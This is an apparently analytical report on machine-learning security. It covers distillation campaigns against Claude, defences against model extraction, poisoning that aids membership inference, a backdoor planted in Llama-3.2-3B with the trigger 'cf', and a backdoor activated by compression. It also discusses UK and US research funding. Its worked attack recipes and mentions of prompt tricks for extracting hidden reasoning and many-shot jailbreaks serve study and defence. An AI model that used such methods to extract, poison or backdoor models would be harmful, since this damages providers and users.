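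Anthropic has given the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies, which it says used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic wrote to two senators in June, saying that people linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million more exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

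In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven companies and gave counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed to it |
|---|---|---:|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
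| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax secretly ran a service that resold access to American models. It also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of forwarding their customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own. Some of these requests contained passwords and other sensitive data.

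The counts come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of staff, and in some cases confirmation from other companies. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests that it was using the answers for training. But not every exchange produced a stolen training example. Most of Zhipu's, for instance, served to clean up data it had already collected.

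It is harder to tell how much the student models gained from their teachers. A joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. It names six companies, including StepFun, which wasn't on Anthropic's list. But some of its dates conflict with the release dates of the models. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and R1 came out at the start of that year. The advisory's list of distilled models is therefore poor evidence of which outputs were used to train which model.

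China's foreign ministry dismissed the September accusations as groundless and a smear, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). The *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, asked Alibaba to comment on the June letter but had received no answer when it published its report. That report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. He called distillation a widely used way to compress models and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors.

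### Attack, breach of terms or ordinary practice?

Distillation uses the same training step whether or not it is illicit. The developer adjusts the student model's parameters until its answers resemble the teacher's. Anthropic does this with its own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and nobody objects. Its definition of illicit distillation therefore also requires the campaign to be industrial in scale, covert and unauthorised.

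Scale is the least convincing of the three. Three queries are enough to copy the two-input spam filter completely, while a hobbyist could send a language model thousands of questions and learn little about how it works. The other two, how someone obtained the answers and whether the provider had tried to withhold them, are better guides.

A customer who openly trains a competing model on a provider's answers breaks a contract if the provider's terms forbid it, and the result is a dispute between two businesses. Anthropic alleges the use of stolen payment cards and other companies' access keys, which is fraud regardless of what the buyer does with the answers. Forwarding customers' private requests to another company without telling them harms the customers, even if no model is trained on the replies.

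When a model reasons before it answers, its developer often shows customers only a summary of the reasoning. Of the forms of model extraction, obtaining the full reasoning comes closest to a breach of confidentiality, because the provider sells customers only the visible answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all used prompts or other tricks to obtain the full reasoning, which is valuable training material.

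Purchased records are the hardest to classify. A company that buys them may never have opened an account with the provider or agreed to its terms. The reseller may have broken its own agreement, and the people whose conversations it sold may have a complaint under privacy law, but the buyer hasn't attacked the model in any technical sense.

Computer Weekly points out that the American developers also face accusations of training on other people's work without permission. This is a fair reply to the claim that learning from someone else's output is theft in itself. A company that distils a rival's model could try the fair use defence that American developers have used in disputes over books, but that defence would not excuse the fake accounts.

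Governments haven't settled the question either. NDTV reports that distillation is not illegal. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned that some of the collecting could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no firm commitment.

### What governments have done

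In April 2026 the White House promised to share information about distillation campaigns, help develop good practice and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Uren (2026) found these steps underwhelming in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In June the US government planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026) reported in mid-October that the government had still not listed any company over distillation, in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

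The American agencies' advisory in September made recommendations to AI companies but did not penalize the accused. In November Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic has argued that chip controls also limit distillation, since a company needs chips to train the student model. The controls could also slow development more broadly. If Moonshot loses all access to computing power abroad, it expects at least a year between major releases instead of the usual six months, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

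### Rounding and withholding scores

A provider can make each answer less informative. If the two-input logistic model rounds its probabilities to one decimal place, the query (1, 0) returns 0.7 instead of 0.731. The attacker then calculates a weight of 0.85 instead of 1.

The attacker can recover the precision lost to rounding by making more queries. The rounded answer switches from 0.5 to 0.6 where the true probability is 0.55 and the log-odds are 0.20. She can locate such a point to within a thousandth of the original search range in ten queries by halving the range each time. Three suitable points give three accurate equations, so the attack takes about 30 queries instead of three.

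If the service returns only labels, she can still find the boundary between them, which here is the line x₁ = x₂. Weights of 10 and −10 would produce the same boundary as 1 and −1, so she can't recover the probabilities. But her copy will give the same label as the original for any input, which is all the fraudster needs.

Coarser answers are also less useful to honest customers. For example, a company that wants to block only mail with a spam probability above 0.9 needs the probability itself. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, identify this trade-off between protection and usefulness as a central difficulty, and add that theory can't yet determine how far a model can be extracted under given restrictions.

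Language model developers face the same choice over reasoning. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the records less useful for training a student model, and since Fable 5.1 it has prevented new accounts from editing earlier parts of conversations that contain reasoning. The American agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could make the answers they collect less useful, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

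### Watching the queries

Monitoring can help against distillation of a language model, which takes many queries, but not against an attack that takes three. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of similar prompts aimed at a few valuable skills. A request for a careful data analysis looks harmless on its own, but not when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The American agencies also suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

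A limit on each account catches only distillers who send many requests per account. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot is said to have passed on almost 300,000 requests from customers with real tasks in ten days, through 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day. A provider can find such a campaign only by linking the accounts to one another.

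Distillers can also replace accounts quickly. When Anthropic banned one of Alibaba's two main pools of accounts, the traffic moved to the other. Uren describes a grey market that sells access to American models in China, often for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Its customers include students and programmers as well as AI companies, and some sellers keep the conversations and sell them as training data. Agents have recruited people in low-income countries to complete identity checks in person. Uren doubts that governments can shut this market down. Stricter checks should still raise its costs, but a provider can't detect a distiller who buys old conversations, because the distiller sends no queries.

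### Watermarks that survive copying

A watermark may help a provider prove that its model was copied, though it doesn't prevent the copying. The provider makes the model respond in a distinctive way that a student model trained on its answers will also learn.

To mark a classifier, the provider could secretly choose 50 unusual inputs and give each an arbitrary wrong label. Suppose an independently trained model would give the chosen label 2% of the time for each input, matching one of the 50 on average. If a competitor's model matches 20, coincidence is practically ruled out. The provider must choose inputs that ordinary customers hardly ever send, because anyone who sends one gets a wrong answer. But a copyist who never sends those inputs, or anything like them, won't pick up the mark.

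The provider of a language model can watermark its output by using a secret key to make the model choose certain words slightly more often. The pattern is detectable over a long text but not in a single sentence, and a student model trained on enough of that text may acquire it. Wang and Luan describe several ways to remove such watermarks, including paraphrasing the text and training a surrogate model to infer the watermarking rule. Distillers who clean and rewrite the answers before training may weaken a watermark without looking for one.

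A watermark that survives training would be good evidence that the provider's outputs were in the training data, but the provider would still need account records to show who had collected them and how. People publish a lot of text written by language models, so a developer who trains on ordinary web pages could pick up a rival's watermark without querying the rival's model.

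## How one attack or defence changes another

Many interactions between attacks and defences depend on how strongly a single training record can influence a model. Poisoning and membership inference both exploit that influence, so a change that affects one is likely to affect the other. Defences can also share a mechanism with attacks. Watermarking a classifier by training it on secret inputs with wrong labels creates a backdoor, so a thief who knows how to remove backdoors may be able to remove the watermark too.

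### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

An attacker who can add records to a training set can use them to learn about records that other people supplied. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who adds data once, before training, and can then only query the model.

Suppose an attacker who can poison the training set wants to know whether it contains a certain patient's record. She needs poison that makes the model's answer depend on whether the real record is there. Adding many copies of the record would not work, because the model would then be confident about the patient either way.

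Tramèr and colleagues prove that this attack can work perfectly against a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the most common label among the k closest training records. With k = 3 and a patient whose correct label is "ill", it works as follows:

1. The attacker adds two copies of the patient's record, one labelled "ill" and the other "healthy".
2. She adds a slightly different record, also labelled "healthy".
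3. She asks the classifier about the patient.

If the real record is in the training set, the three closest records are the real one and the two copies, so "ill" wins two to one. Otherwise, the three closest are all the attacker's, and "healthy" wins two to one. The proof assumes that no other training record is as close to the patient's as the one added in step 2.

A single training record seldom determines a neural network's answer, so the evidence that poisoning aids membership inference against these networks comes from experiments. Tramèr and colleagues added eight poisoned images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 to make it easier to tell whether one chosen image was in the training set. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack's true-positive rate rose from 7% to 59%. If an attacker initially believes the image has a one in 1,000 chance of being a member, a positive result raises that to about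 7% without poisoning and 37% with it. Poisoning had the most effect on records that had been hardest to identify.

Poisoning also helps an attacker recover secrets. With 64 poisoned sentences in the training text, the median number of guesses needed to find a hidden six-digit number fell from 9,018 to 230.

Two hospitals might train a shared model using a cryptographic protocol that hides each one's records from the other. Tramèr and colleagues found that a participant who supplies half the data can, while following the protocol exactly, choose that data so that membership inference against all the other records makes an eighth as many errors. The cryptography protects the records during training, but it doesn't limit what the finished model reveals about them.

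*SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists five studies in which poisoning or backdoors made membership inference against neural networks easier. The size of the effect is less certain. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that earlier tests of the likelihood-ratio attack, which Tramèr and colleagues used as their baseline, often overstated its success by targeting overconfident models.

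### Attackers who share their results

Duddu and colleagues also consider attackers with different goals who cooperate. For example, someone trying to get past the spam filter may send it thousands of messages before one gets through. She has no use for the failed attempts, but a competitor could buy them and the filter's answers to train a copy of the filter.

Duddu and colleagues predict which attacks will help each other by comparing what the first attack produces with what the second needs. For instance, model extraction produces a copy of the target, and several privacy attacks need shadow models that behave like the target. The researchers used this approach to explain earlier work, then tested five combinations they had not found in the literature. The table gives one result for each.

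| First attack | Second attack | Measure | Without the first attack | With it |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Backdoor poisoning | Model extraction | Copy's fidelity, CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 40.1% |
| Model extraction | Property inference | Correct guesses about the share of men, celebrity photographs | 70.0% | 99.0% |
| Reconstruction | Property inference | Correct guesses about the balance of the sexes, celebrity photographs | 63.4% | 87.7% |
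| Reconstruction | Attribute inference | AUC, celebrity photographs | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Reconstruction | Membership inference | Members caught at 1% false positives | 1.5% | 3.5% |

All five results matched the predictions, including that poisoning would not help extraction. But the gain in membership inference was small and shrank to 0.6 points when the attacker used more reconstructed records. The reconstruction attacks also assumed white-box access, which an attacker might have in federated learning but rarely has when attacking a commercial service.

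The extraction result is hard to interpret because the poison also damaged the target. The target's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 62.2% to 33.7%. The copy reached 34.8%, so it was as accurate as the target, even though the two agreed less often. The paper also gives the poison rate as 0.05% in its text and 5% in its results. Wang and Luan cite a 2025 study in which a backdoor made later extraction less effective, so this interaction has some independent support. The other four results are single experiments, although Duddu and colleagues repeated most of them several times.

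### Adversarial training and privacy

Adversarial training can make a model leak more about its training data. It trains the model to give the same answer for slightly altered versions of each training image, which increases that image's influence on the model. This stability carries over poorly to new images. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified 96% of its training images under attack, but only 47% of new ones.

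Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, used this gap to infer whether an image was in the training set. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for both a training image and a new one. After an evasion attack on each, the probability might fall to 0.90 for the training image and 0.40 for the new one. The attacker classifies images whose probability stays high as training images.

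Song and colleagues tested six evasion defences, three of them with provable guarantees, and found that all six increased leakage of membership information. On CIFAR-10, the best membership inference attack was right 57.4% of the time against an ordinary network and 75.7% against an adversarially trained one.

One team has found this consistently, but it measured average accuracy, which doesn't show how many people an attacker could identify with confidence. Today's best robust models also train on far more images, many of them synthetic, which may reduce each real image's influence.

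Later work has tested adversarial training against other attacks. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for measuring how a defence affects risks it was not built for. The library covers evasion, poisoning, model extraction, four kinds of privacy attack and unequal treatment of demographic groups. The results for attribute inference were inconclusive. An attacker's accuracy at inferring race from a face classifier rose from 66.8% to 72.4% at one training budget, but was 67.8% at a larger budget.

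Waheed and colleagues also suggest that adversarial training may make models easier to copy, but the evidence is weak. On a dataset of clothing images, a copy's fidelity rose from 92.4% to 96.2% as they increased the perturbation budget used in adversarial training, but this experiment didn't include an undefended model. In another of their experiments, copies of undefended CIFAR-10 models had an average fidelity of 86.5%, almost the same as the 86.8% for copies of CIFAR-10 models trained with the largest budget.

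Adversarial training can also interfere with methods for proving that a model was stolen. Some providers identify copies by comparing the decision boundaries of two models. Waheed and colleagues cite research in which this kind of fingerprinting failed on adversarially trained models.

### Explanations that give away the model

A lender may explain its decisions so that customers can understand or challenge them, but the same explanations can help someone copy its model. Suppose the spam filter returned each message's score and the gradient, which shows how much each feature affects the score. For the three-link invoice, it would return a score of 2.6 and gradients of 1.2 and 2. The attacker could then calculate the constant as 2.6 − 3 × 1.2 − 2 = −3, and would need one query instead of three.

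Oksuz and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain assumptions, the number of gradient queries needed to copy a neural network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h units grows in proportion to h log h. With labels alone, the number grows at least in proportion to dh. For 100 units and 3,072 inputs, ignoring constant factors, that is hundreds of gradient queries compared with hundreds of thousands of label queries. In an experiment on handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. This is partly because one gradient contains a number for every pixel, whereas a label is a single answer.

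The benefit to attackers is often smaller. One study trained copies with and without explanations in otherwise similar conditions, and the explanations raised the copies' accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10. In another study, pixel-level explanations of images did not help. Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on extraction. Studies have repeatedly found that explanations can help attackers, but no type of explanation was unsafe in every setting.

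A provider that stops returning explanations blocks only the most direct route. Attackers can also:

- calculate explanations themselves from ordinary answers or from a surrogate model
- obtain a report that the provider wrote for another customer
- use internal tools meant for the developer
- study a simplified model that the provider has published to explain the original

Limiting queries wouldn't protect a stolen customer report, which the provider would have to secure like other personal data.

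### Differential privacy against poisoning

Differential privacy limits the influence of every training record, including poisoned ones. If one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, then m records can multiply it by at most e^(mε), leaving aside the small allowance δ. Suppose a model trained on clean data has a 0.1% chance of learning the behaviour an attacker wants. With ε = 1, three poisoned records can raise that chance to at most about 2%. With seven, the limit is about 110%, which rules out nothing, so the guarantee is useful against only a handful of poisoned records.

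In practice, differential privacy can stop more. Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to classify the sentiment of sentences. They planted a backdoor by adding the trigger "cf" to some of the 67,349 training records and giving them the attacker's label. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | Private training, ε = 8 | Private training, ε = 1 |
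|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Ordinary accuracy fell by up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 at ε = 1. Waheed and colleagues say that the pattern follows the mathematical bound, but the bound can't explain the protection against 67 records, since e^67 is too large to limit anything. They also argue, more convincingly, that clipping and noise can drown out a few unusual records but not thousands that push the parameters in the same direction.

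ONION, a defence against text backdoors, deletes words that a language model flags as out of place. It kept the attack success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% at every level of poisoning, but lowered accuracy by about two points. It therefore worked much better than private training against 3,367 poisoned records, though "cf" is an easy trigger for it to find because the letters make no sense in a sentence.

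The evidence that private training helped in this test comes from a single experiment, repeated five times, and studies of smaller models have produced conflicting results. Waheed and colleagues cite one study in which private models were more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones, and another that attributes the benefit to clipping alone, with too little noise for a useful guarantee.

Differential privacy's protection against poisoning that exposes other people's records has a stronger basis. Tramèr and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one, so poisoning cannot raise its limit on membership inference.

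A developer worried about both evasion and privacy might want to combine adversarial training with differential privacy. Amulet can't yet test that combination, because both defences change the training process.

### Compressed models

Evidence is mixed on whether compression makes models easier to fool. One reason is that rounding can either cancel an attack or amplify it. Suppose a compressed network rounds an internal signal to the nearest 0.1, and an attacker can raise the signal by 0.02. A signal of 0.42 rises to 0.44, which still rounds to 0.4, so the attack has no effect. A signal of 0.44 rises to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5 instead of 0.4, so rounding makes the change five times as large.

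Rounding hides the gradients that some attacks rely on, so a compressed model may seem more robust than it is. A fair comparison should therefore also test the model on adversarial examples made using the uncompressed original.

Pruning, which removes less important parameters, could also make a model more or less secure. Bubeck and Sellke's law suggests that a smaller model may be less able to fit its training data smoothly, which would make it less robust. But pruning may also remove neurons that a backdoor depends on, although simple pruning was not very effective at removing backdoors in TrojAI's tests. These findings don't establish which effect is larger in a given model.

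A dishonest supplier could also use compression to activate a backdoor. Suppose the spam filter has eleven extra features that all respond to one unusual phrase, ten with a weight of 0.4 and one with a weight of −4. In the original model these weights cancel out, so the three-link invoice gets a spam probability of 0.931 with or without the phrase. When the company compresses the filter by rounding its parameters to whole numbers, each 0.4 becomes 0 but the −4 remains. The compressed filter gives the invoice a spam probability of 0.881 without the phrase and 0.119 with it.

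## How research funders have organised the work

A government can't tell from separate studies of attacks and defences which weaknesses to study next or which defences deserve funding. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, has tried several ways of deciding, and other British and American bodies have tried different ones.

### The call on machine learning model vulnerabilities

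The Alan Turing Institute issued a call on machine learning model vulnerabilities to help its Defence Artificial Intelligence Research (DARe) programme understand the field and choose priorities. Outside experts would write a report with the Institute on weaknesses in how models are developed, deployed and used in defence. They would also start a toolbox of techniques and a list of relevant open-source software, both meant to improve understanding of how to defend against attacks.

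The year 2023 is unconfirmed because the surviving announcement is undated. The announcement also gives no budget, and neither the winners nor a finished report seems to be public. In September 2023 the Institute published Hinton's *Adversarial AI*, an article on recent attacks, how practical they are and how to build secure systems. Nothing links the article to the call, although their subjects overlap.

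Australia's defence research agency, DST Group, released a similar survey. This scoping study aimed to find deep research problems in adversarial machine learning for cyber security and to connect them with the existing literature and with practical needs in defence. It covers the security of the learning algorithms but not flaws in the software that runs them. The Turing Institute's plan was broader, since development and deployment also involve software.

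DARe used the same design for a narrower subject, AI vulnerabilities and cyber security in space. In a call that closed on 15 October 2024, the Alan Turing Institute asked experts to help write a report on the subject, including known attacks on models in satellite systems. This time it added a short follow-on project on at least one of the problems the report identified.

The Institute had another call open in 2023 that is easy to confuse with the one on model vulnerabilities. *Research positions and project funding call (AI for Cyberdefence, Alan Turing Institute)* (Mavroudis, 2023) advertised it in August, and it closed on 29 September. It came from the Institute's AI for Cyber Defence Research Centre and was mainly about using AI to protect computer networks. According to ResearchConnect's *AI for Cyber Defence (AICD) Research Centre* (2023), the centre wanted autonomous agents that could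 defend a network, adapt to new environments and search for vulnerabilities. Only one of its five strands was directly about attacks on models. It invited research on how well defensive agents withstand adversarial attacks, since an agent that can reconfigure a network could do great damage if someone fooled it.

### The 2024 AI security call

The Alan Turing Institute's next call, the *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024), described the research sought in much more detail. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project and listed 39 numbered topics under five themes.

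| Theme | Topics | One of the questions, in plain words |
|---|---:|---|
| Model security | 8 | Can a tester detect tampering from a model's behaviour alone? |
| Data security | 7 | Which privacy guarantees resist inference attacks and still leave a model accurate and affordable? |
| Learning security | 6 | Can developers build safeguards into training instead of adding them afterwards? |
| AI and cyber security | 8 | Which of a network's internal signals would help to reveal an attack? |
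| Evaluations and safeguards | 10 | How much of a model's possible behaviour does a set of tests cover? |

Some topics in the last two themes are about attacks that use AI, such as automated hacking, and not about attacks on models.

The Institute wanted a theorist to lead each project because it considered analytical solutions more strategically valuable than experimental results. This preference is reasonable, since an experiment on one network may not apply to the next, and stronger attacks have often overturned experimental claims about evasion defences. But theorems depend on assumptions, and real photographs may not meet the one behind the theorem that most images lie close to a class boundary. The preference also fits poorly with the fifth theme, where many topics need experiments. One suggestion was to build a realistic filter for a language model's inputs and outputs and see how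 it fails.

The Institute also encouraged applicants to report dead ends, which researchers usually leave out of their publications. If one team shows that a promising defence can't work, others can avoid spending six months on it. However, the call didn't guarantee that other researchers would learn about these failures. The final reports went to the Institute, and researchers needed its approval before publishing, although it promised not to withhold approval unreasonably.

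The Alan Turing Institute kept the call open for twelve days, from 21 August to 2 September 2024. Only British universities and research institutes could apply, and their researchers had to be in post already. Projects lasted three to six months and had to finish by 31 March 2025. Applicants could propose an extension of up to a year, but the Institute didn't guarantee money for it. These terms favoured teams already working on one of the topics. There was little time to develop a new proof, and theorists couldn't hire a programmer if they needed one.

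### Three of the questions

One topic is whether a model becomes more or less secure as training goes on. Suppose a developer saves a copy of an image classifier at four points in its training. Its ordinary accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, 89% and 90%, while its robust accuracy (its accuracy under attack) goes from 35% to 44%, 41% and 36%. The second copy resists attacks best, but the developer can find that out only by attacking all four. The Alan Turing Institute wanted to know whether mathematics could identify the stretch of training where a model is most robust and steer the model towards it.

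The Institute suggested using the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network by a function that is linear in the parameters. Researchers can then calculate how training will change the outputs without running every update. The approximation works best for very wide networks whose parameters hardly change during training, so the results might not hold for the networks that companies deploy.

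Another topic is provenance, meaning where a model came from and who has changed it. Suppose a supplier offers a language model and says it is a well-known open model fine-tuned on legal documents. The buyer subtracts the open model's parameters from those of the supplier's model. Nearly all the parameters differ by about 0.001, but a few hundred in one layer differ by 0.1. That might mean someone edited this layer by hand to plant a backdoor.

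The Institute asked whether patterns of this kind can distinguish fine-tuning from tampering, whether a buyer could check that a model was trained on the data its supplier claims, and whether anyone could reconstruct a model's "family tree". Comparing the sizes of parameter changes would not be enough to detect tampering, because an attacker can poison the fine-tuning data. The parameters then change through fine-tuning itself, and the changes may look ordinary.

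The third question is how long a test result remains valid. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a test. If these are a random sample of the requests that attackers send, the tester can be 95% confident that the model complies with fewer than 0.3% of attackers' requests. If a customer then fine-tunes or compresses the model, that figure no longer applies. Retesting every variant would be expensive, so the Institute asked what guarantees could carry over.

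A useful guarantee would link the size of the change to its effect. For example, if a proof showed that compression can raise the share of harmful replies by at most one percentage point, a limit of 0.3% before compression would become 1.3% afterwards. Such a proof may be hard to find for fine-tuning. In later experiments with commercial models, fine-tuning on novels led the models to reproduce long passages of other books that they had previously withheld.

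The Institute was also interested in which weaknesses larger models will keep, and cited findings that point in different directions:

- More capable Gemini models resisted attacks that search for strange strings of characters better than weaker ones, but resisted attacks based on meaning less well.
- A separate study found that size made no apparent difference to several automated attacks.
- Larger models were more vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaks, which fill the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

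One of the call's example projects was to estimate how much data an attacker would need to control in order to poison future models. The 2025 study that planted a backdoor with 250 documents, in which both the Turing Institute and the AI Security Institute took part, measured this for one simple behaviour. The study shows that the question was a good one, but there is no sign that the call paid for it, so it is not evidence that the grants worked.

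### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The 2024 call was part of a wider multi-year programme with government agencies. In November 2024, while the first projects were running, the British government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO conference on cyber defence. Oxford Mathematical Institute (2024) gives the government's funding as £8.22 million, enough for about 41 of the Turing Institute's largest grants.

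LASR is a partnership with no shared building or staff. Its members include the Turing Institute, Queen's University Belfast, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre and two government departments, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*. Five Oxford departments support a first group of ten doctoral students, and a separate Oxford centre studies supply chains and national preparedness. The funding is "catalytic", meaning the government expects it to attract investment from industry.

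LASR's partners have different jobs. According to its *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, the Turing Institute runs research programmes at universities in Britain and close allied countries, while Belfast works with companies on security technology that uses AI. The innovation company Plexal deals with industry. In one call, LASR asked companies for ways to protect models on sensors and other small devices in critical infrastructure. An attacker who obtains such a device may be able to copy the model from it, whereas a model in a data centre is exposed only through its interface.

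LASR covers much more than model vulnerabilities. Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security* defines AI security as the defence of models, applications and the systems connected to them, including against ordinary cyber attacks. This broad definition is sensible for an organisation that wants to protect real systems, since permissions and monitoring often determine what an attack can do. It also means the £8.22 million doesn't show how much Britain spends on weaknesses in the models themselves.

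### The Turing Institute's change of direction

The Alan Turing Institute, LASR's national research partner, has had to reorganise since July 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the minister for technology, told it to focus on defence, national security and Britain's own AI capabilities. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reports that the Institute closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that didn't fit its new direction. The Institute planned to deepen its work on AI security, to which its DARe centre already contributed.

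The Institute's main public funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), then reviewed it. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* found clear evidence of scientific excellence, but concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The review panel recommended a single mission focused on national resilience, security and defence. It also recommended "reinstating" external scientific advice, which suggests that the Institute had let this lapse. Arab48's April 2026 report on the review, *فشل وضعف في الأداء*, puts UKRI's grant at £100 million over five years from 2024.

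The criticism applied to the Institute as a whole and is not evidence of how well its security calls worked. UKRI wanted a plan by September 2026 and would then commission an independent assessment of it.

In October 2026 the new chief executive, George Williamson, argued that Britain needs its own AI because foreign systems could be cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). He also warned against relying only on systems that the state can't verify or control, according to UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*. He doubted that Britain could match the spending of the largest laboratories and proposed smaller models that British start-ups could use.

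Owning a model would give British researchers white-box access and a full record of its training, which would answer most questions about its provenance. Ownership wouldn't by itself make the model harder to fool, and its developers would still need to check any data they took from the web.

### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, a separate government body, tests other developers' models and gives grants. In May 2024, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, the government announced up to £8.5 million, in partnership with UKRI and the Turing Institute, for research on "systemic" safety, intended to help society withstand the effects of AI. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* gives the example of limiting fake images by acting on the platforms that spread them instead of the models that make them. A proposal to make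 an image classifier harder to fool would have been a poor fit.

Its later Challenge Fund was closer to model security. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme with up to £200,000 per project. The fund's subjects included misuse of AI, the protection of critical systems and human oversight, so only some of the money was likely to go to the attacks that the Turing Institute had listed.

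The AI Security Institute's own testing is a much larger effort. The institute has about 100 staff and £360 million of government money, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express, and has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. Its red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, got past the safeguards of a new OpenAI chatbot in about six hours. The team reports such problems to the developers, who try to fix them and report back.

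This arrangement is faster than a grant at getting findings to the people who can act on them, but it depends on developers' cooperation. In April 2026 the Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. UA.News reports that leading laboratories later asked that the Institute receive their models only after its American counterpart had checked them.

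### American programmes that fund defences

American agencies have paid teams to build defences and then measured the results. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which aimed to develop a new generation of defences against adversarial attacks (DARPA, 2021). One of its main objectives was a testbed for measuring how well defences work.

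A shared testbed makes results comparable and keeps developers from testing their defences only against weak attacks. It can't replace adaptive attacks, which lowered several scores in the RobustBench ranking.

TrojAI, the intelligence agencies' programme on backdoors, scored detectors on withheld models. Reese and colleagues report that the wider research community took part less than they had hoped, though researchers around the world have used the programme's public datasets. Adapting a detection method from images to language took the teams a lot of work, even when the general approach stayed the same.

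### Comparing the designs

The British schemes differ in what they pay for as much as in how much they pay.

| Scheme | Design | Money announced | Intended product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Institute, model vulnerabilities | Landscape report | None stated | Report, toolbox and software list |
| Turing Institute, AI security (2024) | Thematic grants | £50,000–£200,000 per project | Technical reports and code |
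| Systemic safety grants (2024) | Thematic grants | Up to £8.5 million | Ways for society to adapt to AI |
| Challenge Fund | Thematic grants | £5 million | Research on security and oversight |
| LASR | Standing laboratory | £8.22 million at first | Research, trained people and products |

A landscape report is useful to a funder that doesn't yet know what to ask, but it dates quickly. NIST's taxonomy gives a count of 11,354 papers on a single preprint server from 2021 to July 2024, or about 260 a month, so a report that took six months to write would miss almost 1,600. The taxonomy is public and already provides much of what a landscape report would. A defence report would have to add something that NIST can't, such as which attacks are practical against the models that the armed forces use. DARe's later call on space was better designed because the report led directly to research on a problem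 it had found.

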